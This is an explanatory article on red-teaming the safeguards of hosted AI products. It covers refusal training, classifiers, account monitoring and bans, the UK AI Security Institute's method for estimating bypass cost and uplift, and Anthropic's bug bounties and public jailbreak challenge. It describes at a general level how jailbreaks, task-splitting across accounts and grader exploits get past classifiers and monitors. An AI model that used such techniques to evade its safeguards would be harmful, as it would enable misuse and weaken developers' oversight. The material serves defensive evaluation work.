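# Red-teaming AI product safeguards against deliberate adversarial users

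## Product safeguards and the users who set out to defeat them

A hosted AI product, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, is a model that runs on its developer's servers and that customers reach through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can check who customers are, screen inputs and outputs, keep records, close accounts and change the product quickly, in addition to training the model to behave well. These measures around a released model are called deployment controls, or safeguards, and they limit who can use the model and for what. Almost none of them apply to someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose files are public.

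Red-teaming means testing a system by having people or programs play the attacker. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the 2023 US executive order on AI, which defined red-teaming as an organised effort to find weaknesses in an AI system, often in collaboration with the developer. To test a product's safeguards, the red team plays a deliberate adversarial user, a customer who knows a use is forbidden and keeps changing tactics to do it anyway.

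### One forbidden request, layer by layer

Developers use several controls against misuse, such as a customer seeking practical help with making a chemical weapon, so that one control may catch what another misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) calls this defence in depth. GovAI's survey *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) lists five practices. Two change the model itself, two apply to its deployment (monitoring and access control), and one, evaluation before release, informs the other four.

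The customer first needs an account. Often an email address or phone number is enough, but some companies now ask for more. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a check may appear when a customer tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine integrity checks. An individual has to show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. The check establishes whose documents were used to verify the account. Because it comes before the request, it can't show what the customer will ask. It also does little against thieves who take over accounts that other people verified, or against resellers, which buy or steal access and sell it on.

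Next the request reaches the model. Developers train models to refuse such requests, partly by showing them examples of good refusals and partly by rewarding answers that people or other AI systems prefer. The model receives the current conversation and any instructions or stored memory that the product adds, but no information about the customer's other accounts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, concedes in its report on mitigations that this training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. A model that refuses a direct request may therefore comply with the same request in another form. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a subject area, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". Developers can train against known jailbreaks,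 but the model may then also refuse legitimate medical questions.

Developers can also add a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. They can build one by giving a general language model a short instruction, which is quick to set up but expensive to run on every message, or by training a dedicated model, which takes longer to build but costs less per message. Probes, which are simple classifiers that work on the main model's internal activations, cost even less to run, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new model version.

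Products differ in how they respond to a flag. The company may stop the answer altogether, or it may steer the answer by adding instructions in the background, a method described in Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Fable 5 uses a classifier to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). The older Claude Opus 4.8 then answers instead and the user receives a notice, according to the launch post quoted in Interconnects' newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Another Fable 5 safeguard limited the model's usefulness for frontier AI development without telling the user. The programmer Willison (2026) recorded the outcry over it, and Anthropic apologised in June 2026 and said it would make the safeguard visible. Hidden controls make testing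 harder because testers may mistake their effects for a lack of ability in the model.

Classifiers work from text, and the same text can serve a vaccine researcher or a weapons programme. In a post on Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic wrote that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. At launch, the company responded by blocking almost all biology queries and accepted a great many false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks). Text classifiers are also easy to get around when someone divides a task into innocent-looking parts or spreads it over several accounts, a weakness the Frontier Model Forum notes for classifiers built on a prompted language model.

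Account-level monitoring addresses that weakness by looking for misuse across many requests from one or more accounts. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for conduct that looks harmful only in aggregate. Its investigators also compare an account's activity with normal patterns of use. Much of this happens after the customer has received the answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster supplementary method, in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation immediately after responding. On Fable 5, the ratings flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate. Because the ratings were compared with a classifier's flags, neither detection rate accounts for misuse that both systems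 missed. Still, Anthropic reports that since June the method has found large-scale misuse that its other methods had not identified.

When the company concludes that a customer has broken the rules, it can close the account. Anthropic reports in its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and about a tenth (42,000) succeeded. The total counts accounts rather than people and covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so it doesn't show how many determined adversaries were banned or how many came back. If a banned person opens a new account, it has no record of past violations unless the company can connect it with the old one.

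The last layer is repair. When staff learn of a bypass, they can retrain a classifier or change a rule for all customers at once. They rely partly on outsiders to report bypasses. Anthropic, for example, runs a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. A bypass that its finder keeps private stays open until monitoring detects it or an unrelated change closes it.

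### What an API customer controls

In a chat app, the AI company designs the interface, writes the standing instructions, links each message to an account and decides what to display. An API customer sends requests from its own software and writes its own instructions. It can automate thousands of requests, and it often sells a product to people who have no direct contact with the AI company.

What OpenAI can tell about a customer's end users depends on what the customer passes along. *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide for developers, recommends but does not require that customers attach a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user, to every request. The code lets OpenAI hold back an answer while it runs further checks, or permanently block one end user after a clear violation. If the customer doesn't supply it, OpenAI enforces its rules against the whole organisation. Repeated high-risk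 requests bring an error and a warning email, and if they continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI also leaves it to the customer to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. If the customer is the adversary, the identifiers carry little information, and OpenAI has to rely on the organisation-wide limit.

Large enterprises can control the records too. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) argues that checking each interaction and immediately discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts. The company therefore began keeping data for 30 days with Fable 5. After banks and other regulated firms objected, it designed an alternative that lets customers keep the data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption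 keys. Automated systems still scan a rolling window of traffic, but the flags go to the customer's staff, and Anthropic employees are not required to review them. The service entered public beta in November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). It suits a bank whose credentials have been stolen, because the bank has good reason to act on the flag, but it would probably do less against an organisation that was itself misusing the model.

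### The adversarial user and the accidental one

Deliberate adversarial users differ in their goals, skill, budget, patience and number of accounts. A user may want a single dangerous answer or months of help with fraud. Skill includes both getting past safeguards and knowing the subject, because a user who gets past the safeguards but cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one may gain nothing. The budget pays for queries, tools and accounts. A less patient user may give up after an hour, and a user with more accounts can continue through more bans.

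A bored teenager and a state weapons programme are both adversarial users by this definition, and a safeguard that stops the teenager may barely slow the weapons programme. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore advises developers to write down which threat actors a safeguard is meant to stop and what assumptions they are making. Without this information, nobody can check a claim that the safeguards "prevent misuse".

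Accidental misuse is harmful use by someone who is not trying to defeat the controls. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, makes a similar distinction. It describes attackers who cause a system to bypass its safeguards, and separately mentions inadvertently harmful content, such as when a chatbot fails to discourage a user's interest in self-harm. Asking a forbidden question out of curiosity and dropping the matter after a refusal also counts as accidental misuse.

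Accidental failures and deliberate attacks need different tests. For accidents, the right measure is the failure rate in ordinary traffic. If a product handles a million sensitive conversations and gets one in a thousand wrong, about a thousand people receive a bad answer, and halving the rate halves that number. An average works for accidents because the users who cause them are not searching for inputs that make the system fail. Adversaries are, and a flaw that appears on one phrasing in ten million is all they need, though it hardly moves the average. The right measure for adversaries is the best attack a capable tester can find and how much it cost to find. The research organisation FAR.AI expresses that cost in dollars in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

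### What repetition does to a low failure rate

Even an adversary who learns nothing along the way gains from trying again. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *k* the number of independent attempts. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a safeguard fails on 1% of attempts, an adversary who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. Sixty-nine attempts make success slightly more likely than not, and 300 raise the chance to 95%. If the developer cuts the failure rate tenfold, to 0.1%, the adversary needs about 1,000 attempts for the same 63% chance. Making that many attempts is a real obstacle for someone typing by hand, but a small one for someone using a program.

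Bans reduce a user's chance of success by limiting the number of attempts, *k*. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, and each failure carries a 5% chance of losing the account. The probability that any given attempt ends in a ban is then 0.99 × 0.05, or 0.0495. The chance of ever succeeding from that account is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0495), or about 17%, however patient the user is. With five such accounts that the company does not connect, the chance rises to about 60%. Detecting that several accounts belong to one person can therefore matter as much as the quality of the refusals.

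Attempts are also rarely independent. If one request in a hundred always gets through and the other ninety-nine never do, the average failure rate is still 1%, but a person who sends one of the ninety-nine a hundred times never succeeds. Variation of this kind always makes the overall chance of success lower than the formula gives. But an adversary who adjusts after each refusal raises *p* as the campaign goes on, and one who publishes a working jailbreak saves others from having to find one. Repairing the safeguards lowers *p* again. The 63% illustrates how quickly small chances add up, and a forecast for a real product would need estimates of all these effects.

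### The case for testing the whole system

Plenty of published red-teaming ignores bans and monitoring. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a mistake. They work at Scale AI, which has its own red team. They distinguish between the model (the trained neural network), the product (the application built for some use) and the system (the product together with its monitoring, engineering staff and users).

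Wang and colleagues argue that the operator has time to act, because many harmful uses need the model's cooperation over many turns and many harmful requests lead to no immediate catastrophe. The operator can judge a whole sequence of exchanges instead of one reply, and can patch a newly found jailbreak before many people exploit it. If a small share of users sends a large share of the harmful requests, banning those users removes much of the harm. A laboratory test that allows unlimited, undisguised queries omits these defenses and simulates an attacker whom a real company might have banned on the first day. Wang and colleagues therefore want realistic tests of hosted models to assume limited queries. They also want red teams to test the monitoring itself by trying to complete a forbidden task without detection. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes the related proposal of pairing tests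 of the model with tests of the system across seven stages, from inception to retirement.

This is a position paper, with no experiment to measure how much harm bans prevent. Its reasoning is most convincing for fraud, spam and long hacking campaigns, where an adversary needs the product day after day. The authors acknowledge that it is much weaker where one answer can do outsized damage, because a ban would come too late. The reasoning also depends on the company being able to recognise a returning user, and the authors call for more research on detecting false accounts and proving identity.

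Testing only the whole system can hide a weak layer behind a strong one. If a classifier catches everything, the test doesn't show what the model would do if the classifier failed. If two layers catch and miss the same requests, the second may add nothing. Wang and colleagues, like the Frontier Model Forum, therefore recommend testing the layers separately as well as together. Usually only the developer, or a tester working with the developer, can switch layers off, so outsiders tend to see the combined result and have to guess which control produced it.

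### Choices behind every exercise

Two teams can test the same product in the same week and report very different results, because each team decides five points for itself.

- Who attacks. The testers may be professional jailbreakers, subject experts, a paid crowd or a program. Their skill, resources and motivation will differ from those of a real malicious user, sometimes in the product's favour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that red teams sometimes fail to identify vulnerabilities, so an unsuccessful attack is only as informative as the attacker was good.
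- With what access. A chat account, an API key and a special arrangement with some layers off lead to tests of different things. It also matters whether the testers know which model and which safeguards they face.
- Whether the company knows. In a covert test, the testers use ordinary accounts and do not tell the company. They meet the sign-up checks and monitoring that any stranger would meet, but they cannot ask for logs or isolate a layer while the test is running.
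- Whether bans apply. If the company exempts the testers' accounts, the result describes the refusals and classifiers alone. If it does not, a ban may end the exercise early, and the time it took is itself a finding.
- What counts as success. One forbidden answer is a low bar, and a universal jailbreak a high one. A stricter test looks at uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what an attacker could do with other available tools. Testers who feed a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low, need a measure that says something about harm.

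How to interpret the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a usable answer, also depends on how success is defined. Wang and colleagues point out that a team that makes one successful attempt and stops will report a 100% failure rate, while a team that adds 99 useless attempts will report 1% for the same model. Successes also differ in severity, and one set of bioweapon instructions may be more serious than a hundred minor policy violations. When the real task is too dangerous to attempt, testers substitute a harmless one and must then argue separately that the safeguards would have treated the real request the same way.

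## The UK AI Security Institute's method for estimating what a bypass costs

A jailbreak shows that a safeguard can fail, but before releasing a product, its developer also needs to know how much work the jailbreak took and whether a malicious user would put in that much. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government founded in 2023, has published a method for estimating both. The institute has about 100 employees and no regulatory power, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), so it depends on companies to give it access, which they can refuse. Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

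The institute's basic measure of a bypass is the number of hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI instead measures the cost of a bypass in dollars.

### Five steps, applied to an imagined assistant

In its principles for safeguard evaluation, published in February 2025, the AI Security Institute proposes a five-step procedure that developers can use for any kind of misuse. Suppose a company plans to sell an assistant called Alder through a chat app and an API. Without safeguards, Alder could give a person with no laboratory training real help in making a dangerous pathogen.

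Alder's developer starts by stating what the safeguards must achieve. Its usage policy already forbids customers to use Alder for biological weapons. The institute asks the developer to turn this rule for customers into a requirement for the product, that the safeguards must prevent users from getting Alder's help with such weapons. The requirement must also name a threat actor. Suppose the developer chooses a lone novice with little money.

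The next step is a plan that lists the safeguards, which the institute sorts by purpose. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, stop people who can already use Alder from getting harmful answers. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, keep threat actors out. Maintenance safeguards, such as paying outsiders to report jailbreaks and then fixing the weaknesses, keep the other safeguards effective over time. The plan does not cover protection against theft of the model.

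The plan needs a separate entry for each way of reaching the model. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes the same recommendation, because developers may offer one model with different safeguards on different platforms. The plan should also cover routes that customers don't see. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people working through outside vendors had access to Anthropic's models without the usual biological safeguards. An internal setting had switched off the blocking and the logging of flagged messages. A red team that tested only the public product could have worked for months without discovering this.

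The developer then gathers evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. It can run a fixed set of known harmful requests, use automated attacks, or hire people to attack the whole system or one component. The fixed set is easy to repeat after every update, but it tests Alder only on requests that somebody has already thought of. The institute wants third parties either to collect some of the evidence or to review what the developer collected.

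Because new jailbreaks keep appearing, the developer also writes a plan for regular reassessment. For Alder, this might mean running a new red-team exercise every month and after each model update, and deciding in advance what result would trigger repairs. OpenAI, for example, used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and it has continued testing the model since release.

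Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are good enough together. It writes down its reasons, ideally shows them to outside reviewers, and publishes a version with the sensitive parts removed. Alder's developer might conclude that the chat app is ready and the API isn't.

The procedure does not specify how effective safeguards must be. The institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a requirement that safeguards "must prevent" misuse would, taken literally, block every release. A developer needs a tolerable level of failure and a way to tell whether the product exceeds it.

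### Turning red-team hours into a cost curve

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the institute, describe in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* how a hypothetical developer could estimate the effort a bypass takes. The developer has to defend the claim that its assistant, with safeguards on, does not raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above a chosen threshold. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that the purpose is to let developers set thresholds on measured effectiveness and so justify their release decisions openly.

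The measurement begins with a set of harmful requests, which specialists in the threat write to cover every stage of the project a novice would have to complete. The developer withholds the requests from the staff who build the safeguards so that they don't tune the product to the test.

Red-team members then try to get the requests answered. They may word the requests however they like, split them up and start with the easiest. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). Each member's cost curve plots the requests they have fulfilled against the time they have spent evading safeguards. A slow, steady climb means every request takes fresh effort. A long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise suggests the member has found a universal jailbreak.

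Testers who keep losing their accounts to bans have little time left to look for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore leave the accounts open, tell testers when they would have been banned, and add a time penalty for each ban. A separate team works out the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks. If replacing an Alder account took three days and a tester triggered two bans, the developer would add six days to that tester's total.

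Repairs create the opposite problem. In the paper's example, the developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly found jailbreaks. A tester with a universal jailbreak could finish the whole set of requests in an afternoon, before the next repair, but a novice busy with laboratory work could use only a few answers a day. So during the test, the developer makes repairs after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes sooner.

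The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the period it tested. Clymer and colleagues recognise that this extrapolation is difficult, which is one reason they prefer continuous testing.

### From evasion time to expected harm

The "uplift model" converts the delay into an estimate of harm. It covers novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts as an attempt only a project on which someone spends more than two weeks. The calculation needs these inputs:

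- *a*, the expected number of attempts per year
- *D*, the expected damage from each successful attempt
- f(t), how the time people are willing to invest varies from one person to another
- p_none(t), the chance of success after time *t* if the developer releases no assistant
- p_pre(t), the same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards
- *Q*, the number of harmful requests per day that a novice would make to the assistant without safeguards
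- E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for *r* requests

Only E(r) comes from the red team. Threat specialists estimate the rest, using tests of the model's dangerous capabilities for p_pre and *Q*. For each scenario, the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

In words, the developer averages the chance of success over everyone who makes an attempt, then multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant:

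U = R_post − R_none

To get the success curve for the safeguarded assistant, the developer takes the curve without safeguards and shifts each point to a later time:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose 60 answers represent 30 days of progress without safeguards, and evading the safeguards 60 times takes another 60 days. A novice then needs 90 days to reach the chance of success that would otherwise take 30, and one who gives up after 60 days will not reach it.

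A calculation for Alder with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. Twenty novices a year make an attempt, and each success kills 100 people. With an unprotected Alder, the chance of success rises by one percentage point for every 30 days of work, and without Alder it rises a fifth as fast. A novice can use two answers a day. The red team takes two days to find each jailbreak, and the developer fixes the weakness so quickly that each jailbreak yields only one day's answers. Each day of progress therefore takes three days, two to find a jailbreak and one to use its answers.

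| Novice gives up after | Novices per year | Chance of success, no Alder | Alder without safeguards | Alder with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 | 0.2% | 1% | 0.33% |
| 90 days | 6 | 0.6% | 3% | 1% |
| 180 days | 4 | 1.2% | 6% | 2% |
| **Expected deaths per year** | | **10.4** | **52** | **17.3** |

Alder adds 41.6 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 6.9 with them. If the developer had set its threshold at 10, Alder would pass.

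The result depends heavily on how often an attacker has to spend time evading the safeguards. Suppose the first universal jailbreak still takes two days to find, but nobody repairs the weakness. Each novice loses two days once and then works at full speed, and the uplift rises to 40.3 deaths, almost as high as with no safeguards. For a project lasting months, a one-off delay of a few hours or days is therefore a weak deterrent, and most of the protection has to come from repairs and bans that force the attacker to start again.

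### Hired experts and real attackers

The estimate is cautious only if the testers are at least as good as the people they imitate. Clymer and colleagues require red-team members to be more competent, on average, than individual novices and to have comparable resources. They also worry that testers who own shares in the company may not want to delay a launch, and that bored testers will stop looking for bypasses. The paper's contractors therefore hold no shares, earn a bonus for raising the measured risk, and are dropped if they do much worse than their colleagues.

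In some ways, the institute's testers have a much easier task than a criminal would. For one exercise, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some mitigations and enforcement so they could test parts of the system individually. The expert hours recorded under these conditions probably understate the time an outsider would need.

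Other differences make real attackers stronger. Testers can't buy stolen accounts or forge identity documents, so the developer has to ask specialists how much time such crimes would save. The number of attackers also matters, because a novice can use a jailbreak that someone more skilled has shared or sold. The safety case compares the average tester with the average novice, but comparing the best attack the red team found with the best attack in circulation would be more informative. If real attackers needed one day per jailbreak instead of the red team's two, Alder's uplift would be 15.6 deaths a year and Alder would not meet its threshold.

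### Whether effort deters

In the uplift model's simple account of deterrence, each person will spend a limited amount of time, and safeguards work by using it up. Clymer and colleagues rely on surveys of specialists to estimate how that time varies from person to person. It is hard to see how anyone could check these estimates, because people who abandon plans for mass murder rarely come forward. The most persistent people matter most. In the Alder example, the four who keep going for 180 days make up a fifth of the novices but account for nearly half of the remaining risk.

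Time is also the only deterrent in this model, as its authors acknowledge. A warning that the company may report users to the police could make a user give up on the first day, in which case the model would overstate the risk. A frustrated novice could also switch to a competitor's product with weaker safeguards, which would reduce Alder's contribution to the risk but leave the danger to the public much the same.

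The two success curves are also uncertain, because benchmark scores don't directly show how much an AI system helps a novice. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that researchers should measure this by comparing people who use a frontier model with people who use conventional tools. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) includes such a comparison. Non-experts who used frontier models to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A successful attack requires more than a feasible protocol, so specialists would have to estimate the remaining steps.

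Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that having it is generally more helpful than having no model. They also warn that combining many cautious assumptions could cause false alarms for companies. Their defence of the model is reasonable as long as nobody treats the final number as a measurement. The model is more useful for finding which assumption a release decision depends on and for comparing safeguards.

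### Once a bypass is shared

An estimate made before release can go out of date quickly, because after release far more people search for jailbreaks and some publish what they find. Clymer and colleagues set three rules for the developer in their paper. It may release the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It must keep the red team working after release, for months if necessary, and let the team search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets as a novice might. If the forecast risk exceeds the threshold, it has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

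The paper uses an arbitrary response time of one month and tests it in a simulation. Simulated novices begin their attempts at random times, and on a chosen date a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Those partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster, unprotected speed. In the paper's example, risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response was fast enough.

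The deadline is three months because the simulated projects in this example take a long time. It would be shorter if a few days of help were enough to cause mass harm. Clymer and colleagues say that a month would be too slow in that case, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. The deadline also runs from the day the developer identifies the danger, which may be weeks after people started using a private jailbreak.

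The simulation also assumes that news of a jailbreak does not change how many people make an attempt, or when. That seems optimistic, because a working jailbreak on a public forum could lead more people to try and others to start sooner. If it doubled the number of attempts on Alder, expected deaths with the safeguards defeated would rise from 52 a year to 104.

### How long the institute's experts have needed

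The institute calls a jailbreak universal if it reliably extracts forbidden information that is about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. UK AISI reported that by December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems by then, but it examined some of them for other purposes, so that figure is not a count of jailbroken products.

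Expert time varied greatly by subject and developer, according to figures in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, gave at about the same time as the report.

| What the institute compared | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, on other harmful subjects and on biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
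| Recent models from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The roughly fortyfold increase in the top row is the institute's best-known sign of progress. A publicly known attack worked on the earlier system, while the later one required a new universal jailbreak. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar one. The institute does not name the two systems, and part of the increase may reflect which ones it compared, since the bottom row shows a tenfold difference between models of about the same age.

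Testers also change between exercises. Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric" and says attackers have developed more sophisticated methods whenever defenders have made progress. Seven hours of expert time may therefore represent a different level of protection from one year to the next.

The gap between subjects exists because companies have concentrated their extra classifiers and training on biology, where harmless uses are also easier to separate from harmful ones than in some other fields. UK AISI attributes differences in resistance between models mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack.

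Results from 2026 suggest that companies have begun to extend that effort to hacking. In May, The Star reported that the red team had taken about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, compared with Davies's figure of about ten minutes for subjects outside biology. The newspaper did not say whether the jailbreak was universal, so the two figures may not be comparable. The institute later found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some of them within hours, according to Penligent, a security company summarising OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing offline tests and jailbreak testing by its own staff and outsiders.

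Automation may make expert hours harder to interpret. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) describes an automated attack that beat leading classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI. But the attack triggers so many flags that OpenAI would probably ban a standard account that used it, so the institute recommends monitoring patterns across many requests.

Companies repair what they can after receiving the institute's findings, and the kind of repair greatly affects how much work the next bypass takes. Anthropic responded to one universal jailbreak by redesigning part of its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks that the institute had reported, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones, as Penligent notes. If an attacker can adapt a blocked jailbreak in an hour, regaining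 access takes an hour each time, however long the original jailbreak took to find. If each day's answers required an hour of work, and a working day were eight hours, the imagined Alder would add about 36 deaths a year instead of 6.9.

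## Prize contests and bug bounties for breaking safeguards

A small team of experts has a limited range of ideas, so companies also pay outsiders to attack their safeguards. In a bug bounty, people look for weaknesses in their own time, and the company pays them only for successful attacks they report. In a prize contest, participants attack the same targets during a fixed period and compete for a shared prize pool.

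Anthropic has published unusually detailed results from both kinds of test on its Constitutional Classifiers. The company trains these safety classifiers on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the first version, one classifier read the customer's request and another read the answer as the model produced it, so the system could stop an answer partway through.

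### Anthropic's private bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a private bounty that Anthropic ran on HackerOne. About 800 people applied and the company invited 405, selecting them mostly by having an older Claude model score their applications for effort, skill and ethics. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

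The target was Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by a prototype of the classifiers, and Anthropic told the testers how the system was built. It gave them ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the report answered. An answer passed if an AI grader found at least half as much relevant detail in it as in answers from a model without safeguards. Testers then learned which of their answers had passed and could usually resubmit once.

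None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and only nine had answers to more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report had more than five, and the most successful tester reached six by combining several reports. Anthropic concluded that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It estimated from activity logs and the testers' own estimates that they spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). It paid out $95,000.

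Willison was disappointed that a jailbreak counted as a win only if it worked on every question, since one that worked on some of them would still reveal worrying gaps. The payments did reward partial success, so his objection applies mainly to the headline result. It is partly justified there, because in later tests Anthropic classed any attack that got answers to at least six of eight questions as a "high-risk vulnerability", and some of the nine best reports might have met a similar standard.

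The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any commercial product. The bounty therefore showed how well classifiers can resist attack when false positives hardly matter. Anthropic then trained an improved version to block only chemical-weapons content. This version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 customer conversations. It stopped over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone, but the bounty's testers did not get to attack it.

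The test itself had two problems. Testers found ways to earn points for related but harmless information, so many of the highest-scoring answers were less useful than their scores indicated. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the grading was easier to exploit than the safeguards. One report also appeared to contain a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a software error, which let up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, but the error would have been just as useful to a criminal, and Sharma and colleagues advise developers to red-team the surrounding software too.

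### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration version of the system for anyone to attack. Participants had a week to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the system in more than 300,000 chats. The same number passed the first question, so the count probably leaves out people who didn't. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but two days in it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

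Nobody passed every level of Anthropic's challenge in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. Another entrant's attack was a borderline case because it had to be changed from question to question and the entrant had to supply parts of the last answer. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, more than it had promised. If the challenge had ended after five days, it would have been the company's second test without a winner.

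Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out in a laboratory. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not investigate people who kept triggering them, though it could do both with a real product.

### Four versions of the classifiers

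In further testing, testers could get answers past the original output classifier if they looked harmless on their own, because the classifier judged each answer without seeing the question. Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This worked better but cost 50% more to run. The next version screened everything with a cheaper classifier and sent only about a tenth of the traffic to the expensive one. The production version does the first screening with a probe on the main model's activations, and it costs about 3.5% as much to run as the original pair.

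*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports new bounty rounds for each version, with maximum payments of $25,000 to $35,000. A high-risk break is an attack that got the model to answer at least six of the eight questions in half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Version | Testers' requests | High-risk breaks | Time to find a break | Customer requests refused |
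|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 27 hours on average, for the four that answered all eight questions | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 100 hours, for the one that answered all eight | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 569,000 | 5 | 33 hours on average | 0.036% |
| Production version, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 30 hours | 0.050% |

The fall in refusals is the clearest improvement. Anthropic found that the production version refused 0.05% of requests in a month of live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. This figure includes requests the system was right to refuse, so the share of harmless requests it refused was lower.

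The evidence for greater resistance to attack is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues rank the versions by breaks per thousand requests, and the production version has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single break. If the production version were only as resistant as the two-stage version, 198,000 requests would still have produced at most one break about half the time. Even at the original version's rate, that would have happened about 12% of the time. These calculations make the simplifying assumption that every request has the same independent chance of success.

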